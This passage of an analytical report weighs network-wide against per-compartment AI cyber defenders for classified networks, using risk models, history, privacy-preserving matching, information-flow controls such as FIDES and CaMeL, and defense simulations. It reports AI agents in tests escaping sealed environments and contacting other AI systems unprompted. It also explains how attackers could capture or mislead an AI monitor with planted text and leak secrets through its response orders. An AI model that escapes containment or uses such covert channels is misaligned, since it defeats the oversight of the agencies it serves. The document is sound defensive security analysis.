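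The Atomic Energy Commission considered a similar problem in 1959. It noted that a single shipping or production record might show only a trivial quantity of material, while enough of them together revealed totals that mattered. It chose to classify enough of the records at the higher level that nobody could add up the total from the rest. Doing the same with telemetry would mean keeping some of each compartment's logs out of the joined store, and those logs might contain an intruder's traces.

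### Agents on a shared network

At an intelligence conference in August 2026, Edacheril Mathew warned that one agent's actions could cascade across JWICS and so reach some 600 organizations. He had in mind recent incidents at three AI companies. According to Bennet (2026), in *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*, AI systems undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken out of their sealed environments to look for more information. Mathew was more worried, GovCIO Media reported, that they had also exchanged information with other AI systems on their own.

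ODNI's 2011 standard on audit data describes the intelligence agencies' networks as a "shared risk environment", in which a risk that one agency accepts effectively falls on all of them. If one of the 600 gives an AI agent too much freedom, the others share the consequences.

At the same conference, though, Mathew asked for a data environment where agencies could keep sensitive information together so that people can find and connect it (Jamison, 2026, *DIA, SOCOM Leaders Call for Faster Intel, Secure Networks*), so he was not arguing for closed compartments. His warning is about what agents may do on a network, and a defender with read access but no response authority would avoid much of that risk. Shared risk also supports wider visibility, because if one agency's mistake can hurt 600 organizations, all of them have a reason to want someone watching that agency.

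Stricter guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organizations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also warns that poor separation between agents' environments lets an attacker move from one enclave into others. Taken literally, the guidance would keep compartments closed to AI defenders with network-wide access, but it would also rule out a defender confined to a single compartment, because nearly everything there is sensitive.

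The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since been more encouraging, saying that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It said this in a notice about one of the incidents, in which OpenAI's models reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The notice recommended starting with lower-risk uses and widening permissions as confidence grows, while isolating agents and strictly controlling how they interact with other systems. A program could follow that advice by starting with one defender per compartment, though the advice doesn't rule out joining the compartments later.

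### How often a network-wide defender could fail

A simple model with hypothetical numbers helps show how secure a network-wide defender would have to be.

A program has N compartments of equal value. Each year attackers enter any given compartment with probability p. Separate defenders stop a share s of those intrusions before they do harm, and a network-wide defender stops a larger share, w. But each year there is also a probability q that attackers capture the network-wide defender, which exposes every compartment. The expected number of compartments lost each year is:

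- with separate defenders: Np(1 − s)
- with a network-wide defender: Np(1 − w) + Nq

The network-wide defender is better only if q is less than p(w − s), the chance of an intrusion multiplied by the improvement in stopping it.

Take fifty compartments, with p at 10 percent, s at 50 percent and w at 80 percent. Attackers enter five compartments in an average year. Separate defenders stop half of those intrusions, so the program loses 2.5 compartments. The network-wide defender lets through only one intrusion in five, so the program loses one compartment that way, plus 50q from the chance of capture. The two designs are level when q is 3 percent, or about one capture in 33 years. (The formula counts a compartment twice if attackers both enter it and capture the defender. Correcting for that moves the threshold only to 3.06 percent.)

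| Assumptions | q must be below |
|---|---|
| p = 10%, s = 50%, w = 80% | 3% |
| Each missed intrusion spreads, so that it costs two compartments | 6% |
| It costs two with separate defenders, but one with a network-wide defender | 8% |
| Attackers enter each compartment with a yearly probability of only 2% | 0.6% |
| The network-wide defender stops only 60% of intrusions | 1% |

When intrusions spread, the case for a network-wide defender is stronger, because each intrusion it stops prevents more damage. The case is stronger still if the wide view also keeps the remaining intrusions from spreading, as its supporters expect. But the fourth row weakens their case for programs whose compartments are already hard to enter. Better detection can prevent little further damage there, so a network-wide defender would have to be extremely hard to capture to be worth using.

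Several of the model's assumptions favor closed compartments. It assumes that the separate defenders can't be captured. If all fifty were copies of the same product, a single flaw or poisoned update might compromise all of them, and separating them would add little protection. The model also assumes that whoever captures the network-wide defender gets everything. If that defender read only logs, and the logs were worth a fifth as much as the secrets, the 3 percent threshold would rise to 15 percent. Compilation therefore matters to the case for closed compartments, because the more the combined logs reveal, the less the program gains by withholding the content.

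Another assumption that favors the network-wide defender is that q, like the threshold, stays the same however many compartments there are. In practice q probably rises, because a defender that covers more compartments is a more valuable target and reads text from more places where an intruder could plant instructions. Suppose each compartment adds an independent 0.1 percent yearly chance that attackers capture the defender through it. The total yearly chance is then about 3 percent for a program of 30 compartments and nearly 5 percent for one of 50. On those numbers, a network-wide defender would make sense for a small program but not for a large one.

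The two designs also fail differently, even when their expected losses are equal. When q is 3 percent, each loses an average of 2.5 compartments a year. With separate defenders and independent intrusions, the chance of losing ten or more compartments in a year is about 1 in 6,300. With a network-wide defender, the chance of losing all fifty is 3 percent a year and about 26 percent over a decade.

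A government would probably much rather lose 2.5 compartments a year for 20 years than lose 50 in one night. After a small loss, it can change codes, move people and rely on other programs while it rebuilds the damaged one. If it loses them all at once, it has no intact programs to rely on, and the few people qualified to rebuild one program have to rebuild all of them. Secrets may also be worth more to the thief as a set, since a missile's design, weaknesses and test schedule are more useful together.

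One way to represent this is to let the harm grow with the square of the number of compartments lost in a year, so that losing ten is a hundred times as bad as losing one. The threshold for the program of fifty compartments then falls from 3 percent to about 0.27 percent, or one capture in roughly 370 years. Squaring is arbitrary, and a gentler curve would give a higher threshold. But attackers have captured monitoring systems before, and it would be hard to show that a new AI system would be captured so rarely.

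Separate defenders can also lose everything at once if the compartments share a weakness, as they did in the three-building example. The 1 in 6,300 figure holds only if a program's compartments really are separate.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The main objection to closed compartments is that secrecy can hide a danger from the people who could fix it. Feynman described a case from the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos was designing the bomb while a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated U-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the rest. Most people at Oak Ridge didn't know what the uranium was for, and the Army didn't want them to know.

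Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of U-235 wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all the information about Los Alamos in one place, but he went. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green water, a uranium solution, and asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it. When they said yes, he asked if it wouldn't explode.

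The Army had thought about this. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. Feynman said that in water, perhaps a hundredth as much could start a reaction, and that the radiation would kill people nearby.

Los Alamos worked out safe limits and sent Feynman to deliver them. He found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room, but not another stock on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stocks that were each safe alone might not be safe together. As with the three-building problem, someone had to see both rooms to recognize the risk.

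The colonel in charge at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff safety rules without explaining them. Feynman replied, as J. Robert Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety on those terms. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. Feynman told this story long afterward and may have embellished it, but its main point is plausible: people who don't know why a rule exists are bad at applying it to cases it wasn't written for.

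In 2018, GAO found a similar problem in the Pentagon's weapons programs. Officials on one heavily connected weapon said it was only as secure as its weakest link, but classification kept them from learning about vulnerabilities in the systems it connected to. The office that assessed weapons for vulnerabilities was not allowed to tell other programs which specific vulnerabilities it had found. Some of the systems' defenders lacked the clearances to see threat information. Experts told GAO that new systems could repeat old design flaws because their designers had never heard about them.

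Supporters of closed compartments can draw much of their reply from Feynman's own story. Oak Ridge became safer because a responsible officer decided, in five minutes, to release particular facts to particular people. Nobody gave Oak Ridge the bomb's full design. Feynman saw the whole plant, but as an escorted visitor. A program could treat security flaws the same way, by sending a small cleared team through one compartment at a time and letting it carry out warnings but no records. Unlike uranium, an intelligence service would also try to recruit the inspector, and it would try harder the more the inspector could see.

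Feynman's other stories from Los Alamos also support keeping compartments closed. He once borrowed a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, who was using it to take the laboratory's secrets to Santa Fe for the Soviet Union. After the war, the laboratory kept its documents in a vault with armed guards outside. The man who decided which documents to declassify got tired of walking there, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed the combination, 27-18-28, from the mathematical constant e, and it opened all nine. The man had a legitimate need to read everything, but he had met it by making a second complete set of the secrets with much weaker protection than the first.

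GAO reported that the Pentagon had so far chosen to protect information rather than share it, perhaps because the stakes were so high, and agreed that its worries about espionage were warranted. But releasing specific facts to specific people works only if someone knows who needs which facts. Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about the measurements, and nobody had sent him to look for dangerous storage, because the people who understood slow neutrons didn't know how the plant was handling its uranium, and those handling it had never heard of slow neutrons.

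## The case for partial visibility, and how such designs work

A third position holds that a defender can catch most of what it would catch with a wide view while seeing only a small part of what the compartments hold. The best argument for it is the case of the three-building intruder. A defender could catch that intruder without reading any files, and a program can disguise even the account names.

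In the earlier model of fifty compartments, a network-wide defender that stopped 80 percent of intrusions, against 50 percent for separate defenders, was worth having only if attackers captured it in fewer than 3 percent of years. Suppose a more limited defender stops 70 percent, but capturing it exposes only a twentieth of each compartment's value. The threshold then rises to 40 percent of years (10% × 20% ÷ 1/20). The 70 percent and one-twentieth figures are invented, and people disagree about whether any real design can keep that much detection while exposing that little.

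### Passing up only alerts

In the simplest design, each compartment has a defender that can read all of that compartment's records and sends a short alert to a central desk when something looks wrong. The desk learns when and in which compartment something happened, but doesn't see the logs. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025) write in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* that most research on joint detection has worked this way.

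As the three-building example showed, a local defender may see nothing worth sending. The program could lower the bar and have a machine read the weaker alerts. If each defender reported every unusual backup, three reports at once on the Tuesday would stand out. But someone would have to decide in advance that backups were worth reporting. If there were 200 such event types, and each occurred in a given compartment on one evening in twenty, fifty compartments would send 500 reports an evening, and the alerts would be turning into a central log store.

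Arpaci and colleagues build on research by Zabarah and colleagues, who used raw network records from several institutions to find attacks that no single institution would have detected. Their rule, which treats an outside address as malicious if it contacts at least three institutions within a set period, caught 95 percent of attacks on multiple institutions. One connection from an unfamiliar address is rarely worth an alert, so a system that shared only alerts would miss many of these attacks.

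Alerts also leak information if they include file names or a written explanation. A fixed format with a time, an event type and a severity leaks less and gives an intruder less room to plant text for the central system to read. Neither kind of alert helps if the intruder controls the local defender, because a captured defender that sends nothing looks the same as one with nothing to report.

### Matching accounts without naming them

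Compartments can compare raw records without revealing them by replacing every entry with a token before sending it. If the tokens are ordinary hashes, anyone with a staff directory can hash every name in it and look for the results among the tokens. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret number, the key. The same entry and key always produce the same token, but someone without the key can't test guesses.

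A token for the administrator's account alone would be useless in the three-building example, since that account is active in all three compartments on ordinary days. The compartments need to hash something more specific, such as the account, the action and a ten-minute window together. With made-up tokens, and the start of each window in brackets, the Tuesday evening looks like this:

| Compartment | Logon | Account added to backup group | Archive copied out |
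|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1c9e (20:00) | 7fa2 (20:30) | d405 (20:40) |
| B | 58b1 (20:20) | 7fa2 (20:30) | d405 (20:40) |
| C | 58b1 (20:20) | 7fa2 (20:30) | 93ce (20:50) |

The matching service sees only the tokens, in shuffled order. It notices 7fa2 three times and tells each compartment that this token matched. A, B and C look up their own entries, and their security officers can then establish that one administrator was apparently at keyboards in three buildings within two minutes. (Events on either side of a window's edge would fail to match, so each compartment would also submit its entries under a second set of windows that starts five minutes later.)

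The service also sees 58b1 and d405 twice each. Arpaci and colleagues point out that with plain keyed hashes, whoever compares the tokens learns how much any two lists have in common. In the earlier example of a sensor compartment and a missile compartment, six engineers worked in both. If the compartments hashed their staff lists, the service would find six shared tokens and could guess that the sensor was for the missile without learning any names.

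Private set intersection methods avoid this leak by revealing only the entries that lists share. In the basic two-party version, one side learns the shared entries and the other learns only the length of the first side's list. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a stricter version that reveals only the number of shared entries. Arpaci and colleagues extend the idea to many parties and reveal only entries that appear on at least a chosen number of lists. If that number is three, the service finds 7fa2, while 58b1, d405 and the six engineers stay hidden.

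Their method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola but two don't:

1. Each compartment uses a secret key to turn an entry into a parabola that passes through the origin. Compartments with the same entry get the same parabola.
2. Each submits one point on it. A gives the height at 1, B the height at 2 and C the height at 3.
3. The key also determines which numbered slots the point goes into. Each compartment fills its empty slots with random numbers, so the service can't tell which are real.
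4. For each slot, the service takes the points from three compartments and works out the parabola through them. If it passes through the origin, the three had the same entry.

Two matching points reveal nothing, because any two points lie on some parabola through the origin. Sometimes more than one entry maps to the same slot, which can hold only one, so each compartment fills 20 tables of slots. This makes the chance of missing a match less than one in a trillion.

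The researchers tried this on a week of connection records from 54 Canadian research and educational institutions, which currently send their logs to a shared network provider in readable form. On average, 33 institutions took part in each hourly run, the longest list had about 144,000 addresses, and finding the matches took 170 seconds. Fifty compartments would require about 3.6 times as many comparisons, which would take roughly ten minutes for lists of that length, though a compartment with a hundred employees would probably have much shorter lists. Hourly runs would have been too slow for the three-building intruder, whose last archive left at 20:51. A run every ten minutes could have flagged 7fa2 just after 20:40, about four minutes before the first archive left.

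In the faster version of this design, every compartment holds the key and must keep it from the matching service's operator. If a spy in any compartment gave the operator the key, the operator could test guesses against everyone's entries. Another version splits the key among several holders and stays safe as long as at least one of them doesn't collude with the operator, but preparing the lists takes about ten times as long.

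Both versions assume that compartments follow the rules. An intruder who controls A's log collector can leave out the incriminating entry, or add guesses to A's list to learn what other compartments have. Both also find only exact matches. Malware that rewrites itself every hour, as PROMPTFLUX was built to do, gets a new token each time, and an intruder who uses a different stolen account in each compartment leaves three unrelated tokens.

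### One-way collection

Another design collects the logs at a higher level of classification and lets nothing come back down. It follows a model that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the early 1970s to put the Pentagon's classification policy into mathematical form. Its two main rules are that a user or program may not read information above its own level and may not write information to a lower one. The second rule stops someone with access to secrets from copying them, by accident or on purpose, to a place where people without that access can read them.

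A level in this model is a classification together with a set of compartments. A Top Secret monitor admitted to A, B and C is above a Top Secret workstation admitted only to A. A workstation admitted only to A and one admitted only to B are neither above nor below each other, so no data may pass between them.

Sending A's logs to the monitor obeys both rules, because the workstation writes up and the monitor reads down. A program can enforce this one-way flow physically with a data diode, such as an optical cable with a light source at the lower end and only a sensor at the upper end.

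The monitor's response commands break the second rule. An order to lock an account in A carries information from a level that includes B and C to one that doesn't. Even a harmless-looking order can carry a message through the choice of account and time. If the monitor can lock any of 1,000 accounts in any minute of an hour, each order is one of 60,000 possibilities, which is enough to encode almost two letters of text. An attacker who captured the monitor could use these orders to slowly pass B's secrets to an accomplice in A.

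Bell and LaPadula allowed exceptions for "trusted subjects", users or programs that somebody has shown can safely write to a lower level. A security officer who reads the monitor's alarm and phones A acts as a trusted subject, as does a small, carefully checked program that passes down only a few fixed orders. If the program can only choose once an hour whether to freeze all of A's administrator accounts, it leaks at most one bit an hour. But a freeze also locks out every honest administrator in A.

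One-way collection prevents the monitor from sending anything to the compartments, even a question. It can't request another file from a workstation or confirm to the sender that last night's logs arrived. Each compartment therefore has to send everything the monitor might need, which encourages the program to collect more. The monitor can still read all the combined logs, so an attacker who captures it can read them too.

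The diode does make those logs harder to steal. An intruder in A can mislead the monitor by planting text in a log, but the monitor can't send anything back through the diode. The attacker needs another way to get the logs out, perhaps through the monitor's staff or its software updates.

The diode doesn't stop the planted text from reaching the monitor. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules to protect the reliability of data rather than its secrecy. Under Biba's rules, a trusted system may not read data that a less trusted one could have altered. A defender can't follow them strictly, because its job is to read what intruders leave behind.

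### Sharing a model instead of logs

Federated learning lets compartments share what their defenders have learned without sharing their logs. Each compartment trains a copy of the same detection model on its own logs and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes and sends back an improved model. A defender in one compartment can then benefit from what was learned in an attack on another.

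The changes can still reveal the logs, because each one is computed from particular records and an attacker can sometimes work backward from it to those records, a technique called gradient inversion. In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi showed in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* how to rebuild training data exactly from a single round of updates. An attacker who only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128. They also tested the method on data in tables, which is closer to what logs look like.

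Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that rebuilding images this way was improbable with modern image models, even when the update came from a single image. The results may not conflict, because Valadi and colleagues tested attacks that search for an image that would have produced the observed change, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi calculate the records directly. Updates to language models may also expose sensitive text, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), and a defender that reads logs as text would presumably share that risk. A cautious program would have to classify each update as highly as the logs behind it unless tests on its own detector showed otherwise. The improved model also carries traces of B back to A, which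 Bell and LaPadula's rules forbid.

Federated learning also doesn't solve the three-building problem. Even if a federated detector were as accurate as one trained on all the logs together, each copy would see only its own compartment's backup on the Tuesday evening. The copies share what they learn in training from past attacks, but they don't exchange events as they happen. An attacker who controls one compartment can also send model updates that train every copy to ignore a particular program.

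### Access that expires

A program can also leave the records where they are and open them to the defender only for a particular task. Under attribute-based access, a computer checks facts about each request for data, such as who is asking, for what task, from which machine, and how sensitive the data is. Time-limited access adds an expiry, after which the defender has to ask again.

In the three-building example, the defender might see only tokens on an ordinary night. The triple match would give it two hours of access to the file names and scripts in A, B and C, but not to those in the other 47 compartments of a 50-compartment program. It could find out whether the backup was legitimate without permanent access to any compartment's files.

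The protection depends on how long the attacker stays. Suppose the defender runs 20 investigations a year, and each opens three of the fifty compartments for two hours. An attacker who captures the defender at a random moment and must act at once has about a 1 in 220 chance of finding anything open. An attacker who stays for a year and watches every investigation sees inside about 35 of the fifty, if each investigation opens three at random. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to get compartments opened.

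Douglas Cossa's planned identity system would provide some of what this requires. Breaking Defense compares it to issuing each AI agent a digital birth certificate. Cossa pairs it with fine-grained entitlements, which are permissions for particular data and functions rather than a whole network. He expects this to become one of the intelligence agencies' shared services this year and argues that it will speed up work by getting data to exactly the functions that need it.

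Adm. Frank Bradley wants need-to-know "enforced at the data level", which presumably means the system checks each record before releasing it instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. His command also wants access decisions to depend on a device's health, location and behavior. Neither proposal was about a defender that crosses compartments, but the same controls could limit one.

Anyone who controls the service that issues identities and permissions could open any compartment, so the service could become another single point of compromise. However, the service would need only the rules for who may read which records, not the contents of those records.

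### Labels that follow what an agent reads

Revoking a defender's access doesn't erase what it has already read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that access control determines whether an agent may have data but doesn't govern what the agent does with it. A defender that legitimately read a list of A's files at nine could still put it in a report to C at ten.

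Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything made from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies this method to AI agents. One kind of label in FIDES lists the people allowed to read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result.

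Those lists shrink quickly when a defender works across compartments. If 40 people may read A's records, 60 may read C's, and six engineers may read both, anything the defender writes after reading both may go only to those six. None of them is likely to be a security officer. After the defender reads B's records as well, there may be nobody left. In that case, it can't tell the officer in charge of any of the compartments its most useful finding, that one account was active in all three.

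This is called label creep, and it was already possible under a 1969 scheme in which a file took on the highest classification its user had open. Checking the spelling of a word in a Secret report could make the shared dictionary Secret for everyone.

FIDES limits the problem by hiding some data from the agent. If reading a file would make the agent's label more restrictive, the system stores the file under a variable name, and the agent can pass the name along without seeing the contents. A separate model with no tools can read the file and answer a question about it, and the system can limit the answer to yes or no. The program can then treat that answer as safe to release even though the file is not.

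In the three-building example, the separate model could read the logs and answer whether one account had run commands in all three compartments within three minutes. The defender would see only "yes" and could alert all three officers. The program would also have to limit how many questions the defender may ask, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one name out of a million.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, divides the work more strictly. One model sees the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program, while a second, which can't use tools, reads any untrusted material. Each piece of data carries a record of where it came from and who may have it, which the system checks before every action (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). Because the first model writes the plan before reading any data, CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are known in advance,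 whereas an investigator usually decides what to look at next based on what was in the last log.

These protections make agents less useful. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces. The checks stopped every real attack in the tests, but they also blocked legitimate work. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agents completed these percentages of tasks when nobody was attacking:

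| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

A stronger model used the hidden variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. But newer models still complete fewer tasks when such controls are on. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. It completed 13 to 17 of the 21 Slack tasks without its data-flow policies and 4 to 6 with them. The paper promotes a rival system, which completed 8 to 10 of the tasks with policies on. In *SPA* (2026), turning on label checks cut an agent's success rate from 53 to 29 percent.

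Helping an agent recover after a refusal seems to work better than refusing alone. The system in *APPA* (2026) offers the agent a permitted way to continue, and it completed 64 to 77 percent of tasks on one benchmark while none of 720 attacks succeeded.

These figures probably have little bearing on compartments, where the main concern is secrecy. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data from the agent, regardless of whether it was confidential, and much of the performance loss came from rules that stop untrusted text from influencing important actions.

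Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied sensitive labels more directly, though in a simulation without real AI models. They divided 20-step tasks among several agents and counted how many steps ended up with a sensitive label. The most steps were labeled when agents communicated through a central hub, because the hub picked up the label of everything it forwarded. When four of the 20 steps started out sensitive, the share of labeled steps was about five percentage points higher with a hub than with direct links.

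A network-wide defender that gathers reports from every compartment is that kind of hub. Adding more agents and linking them directly reduced label creep, but it also creates more connections to monitor. Fifty agents have 1,225 connections if they are all linked directly, compared with 50 if each is linked only to a hub. Giving the sensitive steps to a few specialized agents also helped. No arrangement prevented label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

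An officer admitted to A, B and C could do that by reading the defender's finding and releasing one sentence to each compartment, if one was on duty at 20:33. Software can do some of it by estimating which inputs affected the agent's output. In one test, the method in *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, but it missed a necessary label in 3.9 percent of episodes. That error rate may be acceptable for an office assistant. At the same rate, a defender that ran 1,000 investigations would miss a necessary label in about 39 of them.

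Labels can also miss information that an agent gives away through its choices. If a defender tightened security in A whenever B had a weapon test coming, A's staff could work out the date of the test without receiving any labeled data. FIDES tracks data that passes directly, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who watches the agent's actions may still infer what it has read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports tests in which FIDES missed 23 of 40 such indirect flows and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no information had flowed.

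### Separating the administrators

All these designs need people to hold the keys, write the rules and approve exceptions. Someone who could do all this and edit the audit log could open a compartment, copy its contents and erase the evidence. Separation of duties means that different people do these jobs. One person runs the machines, another sets permissions and a third reads the audit logs.

Peking University's rules for network security staff (*网络安全工作人员管理规定*) divide the work similarly. A security administrator handles warnings and incidents, a network administrator designs the campus network, and an audit administrator reviews the audit reports of important systems and tells a supervisor about any violations.

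For an AI defender, one office could run the system while another decided which records it may open and for how long. A third would log every question the defender asked, in a store that neither the defender nor the other two offices could change. The log would help only if an auditor read it. A corrupt system administrator could still copy files off a machine they maintain, but couldn't give themselves access to more compartments or delete the record of what they did.

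A program might use AI systems for all three jobs because they could work all night. If they were copies of one model, though, text that misled the defender might also mislead the system approving its requests and the one auditing it, so at least one job should go to a person or a different model. Using people for all three jobs is expensive, since a program with fifty compartments and three people for each would have to clear, pay and monitor 150 people. Managers short of cleared staff will be tempted to let one person do two of the jobs, and anyone who both sets permissions and reads the audit logs can open a compartment and then ignore the record of it.

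## How much detection is lost when each defender sees one segment

The case for a network-wide AI defender depends on how many more intrusions it would stop than separate defenders would. The gap of 30 percentage points in the earlier model of fifty compartments was invented. To measure the actual gap, researchers would have to run the same defenders against the same attackers twice, changing only whether the defenders have separate views or a shared one.

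Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how much detection is lost when each defender sees only one segment. The closest evidence comes from a military simulation of a divided network, research on how detectors learn, and a 2023 theft of US government email.

### Five defenders on one base

The simulation is TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition that ran in 2024. TTCP is a defense research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Teams submitted software to defend a fictional military base and the drones it operates.

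The base has two deployed networks, A and B, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. Each of those four zones has its own defender, and a fifth defender guards all three zones of the headquarters. The contractor network that controls the drones has no defender, so the attackers always keep a foothold there.

A defender sees alerts only from machines in its own zones. It also knows the current phase of the mission and which connections the firewalls allow. The alerts are unreliable. An attacker's fast scan raises an alert 75 percent of the time and a slow scan 25 percent of the time, while about 1 percent of ordinary users' actions set off false alerts. The defender can examine a machine, plant a decoy service, stop malicious processes, block traffic between zones, or restore a machine to a known good state. It can also send other defenders eight bits at a time, enough for about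 one letter of text.

The links allowed between zones change as the mission proceeds. At first, the headquarters and both restricted zones may connect to one another and to the internet. When mission A starts, operational zone A may not connect to any other zone, and restricted zone A may connect only to headquarters. The same limits then apply to B's zones. The defenders' messages can still get through.

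Defenders start at zero and lose points when users can't work, when users reach a compromised service, or when an attacker disrupts a machine. A failed task in operational zone A loses them one point in the first phase and ten during mission A. The final score is the average over 100 simulated runs of 500 steps each.

| Defenders | Average score |
|---|---|
| None active | −6,592.68 |
| KEEP, fifth of 14 entries | −193.68 |
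| H-MARL Expert, published after the competition | −129.53 |
| Second place | −118.46 |
| First place | −113.81 |

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes KEEP, a team of five defenders that learned by trial and error, each separately for its own part of the network. In the version that entered the competition, the defenders sent no messages but still avoided 97 percent of the penalties that inactive defenders would have received. The score for inactive defenders comes from *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the benchmark by Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026).

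That leaves very little for a shared view to improve. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), who introduced H-MARL in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, put the attackers' average gain in the undefended contractor network at about 60 points. If that also held for the winning entry, better defense of any kind could have improved its score by only about 54 points, on a scale where doing nothing loses more than 6,500.

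### An attacker that mostly stays put

Separate defenders do so well partly because each of the standard attacker's agents scans mostly within its own zone. Singh and colleagues point out that this leaves the defenders little need to coordinate. The intruder in the three-building example, by contrast, used one account in three compartments within two minutes. A simulation whose intruders seldom cross boundaries can't show much about the value of network-wide visibility, because the main advantage of a defender with that visibility is seeing both sides of a boundary.

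The scoring is also a poor fit for espionage. It penalizes disruption, so an intruder who copied every file on the base and broke nothing would barely lower the defenders' score. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) met a version of this problem in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, their language-model defenders scored worse than no defenders at all. They concluded that the score did not properly reflect how secure the network was.

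*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier round of the competition in which a single defender could monitor the whole network. Its scores can't be meaningfully compared with those of the five separate defenders, because that network was smaller, the runs lasted at most 100 steps, and the points measured different things. The organizers moved to several defenders partly because single ones scale badly to large networks, according to *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues). A network-wide defender for fifty compartments might have the same problem.

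### Warnings between defenders

Singh and colleagues tested whether messages between defenders help, after changing both the attacker and the defenders to make the messages more useful. Once the attacker knew of another zone, it scanned outside its own zone half the time. The defenders used 90 percent of their actions on decoys. When a machine touched a decoy, the defender that owned the decoy broadcast the machine's zone and number, and the defender responsible for that machine treated the message as a sign of infection.

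The messages helped only a little. Singh and colleagues blame stealthy scans, false alerts, and phishing, which lets attackers appear inside a zone without crossing a boundary. They plot the benefit as a curve but don't give a figure. The test also covers only one narrow form of sharing, passing alerts. The defender that received a warning could not look at the records behind it, and no defender could search everyone's logs for the same account.

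An earlier simulation built on the same software produced more encouraging evidence. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Wang and Dechene, 2024) describes a study in which defenders that could communicate outperformed otherwise similar defenders that could not. Communication probably matters more in some simulated networks than in others.

Castro and colleagues instead had each defender use the eight bits to report which other zones suspicious activity was coming from, how badly its own zone was compromised, and whether it was busy. A language model sometimes misread these messages, for instance by attributing a warning from defender 3 to defender 4. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Castro and colleagues ran only two simulated episodes per setting and never ran the same team without messages, so their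 results don't show whether the messages helped.

### An all-seeing supervisor

The audit by Rice and colleagues doesn't test shared views either, but one of its experiments gives a rough idea of how much defenders could gain from better information. They added a supervisor that reads the simulation's true state, including every infected machine in every zone, which no real system could do. When the local defender is free, the supervisor orders it to restore one of those machines, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender.

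| Defenders | Attacker | Score alone | Score with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Standard | −187 | −175 |
| H-MARL Expert | Standard | −136 | −133 |
| KEEP | Harsher | −1,116 | −491 |
| H-MARL Expert | Harsher | −843 | −428 |

The harsher attacker takes control of machines faster, keeps returning to the ones it controls, and spends more time disrupting them. Perfect information roughly halved the losses from this attacker. The supervisor made little difference against the standard attacker, and the gain for H-MARL Expert could easily have been due to chance.

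A shared view would presumably be worth less than this, because much of what the supervisor knew concerned infections that a local defender had missed in its own zone. When KEEP restored a machine, an intruder was on it only 46 percent of the time. Better local detection could capture some of the supervisor's gain without anyone combining records. The figures aren't a strict upper limit, though, because a smarter supervisor with the same knowledge could also have blocked traffic or stopped processes.

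In another version, the supervisor sent orders without waiting for the local defender to finish its current action, and the simulator silently discarded any that arrived too early. Against the harsher attacker, only 36 percent of its orders to H-MARL Expert took effect, and the supervisor's gain fell from 415 points to 99. Real software would probably queue the orders, but a joined defender with read-only access would have a similar problem if it reported an intruder to a security officer who was busy with another alarm.

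### What the scores can't resolve

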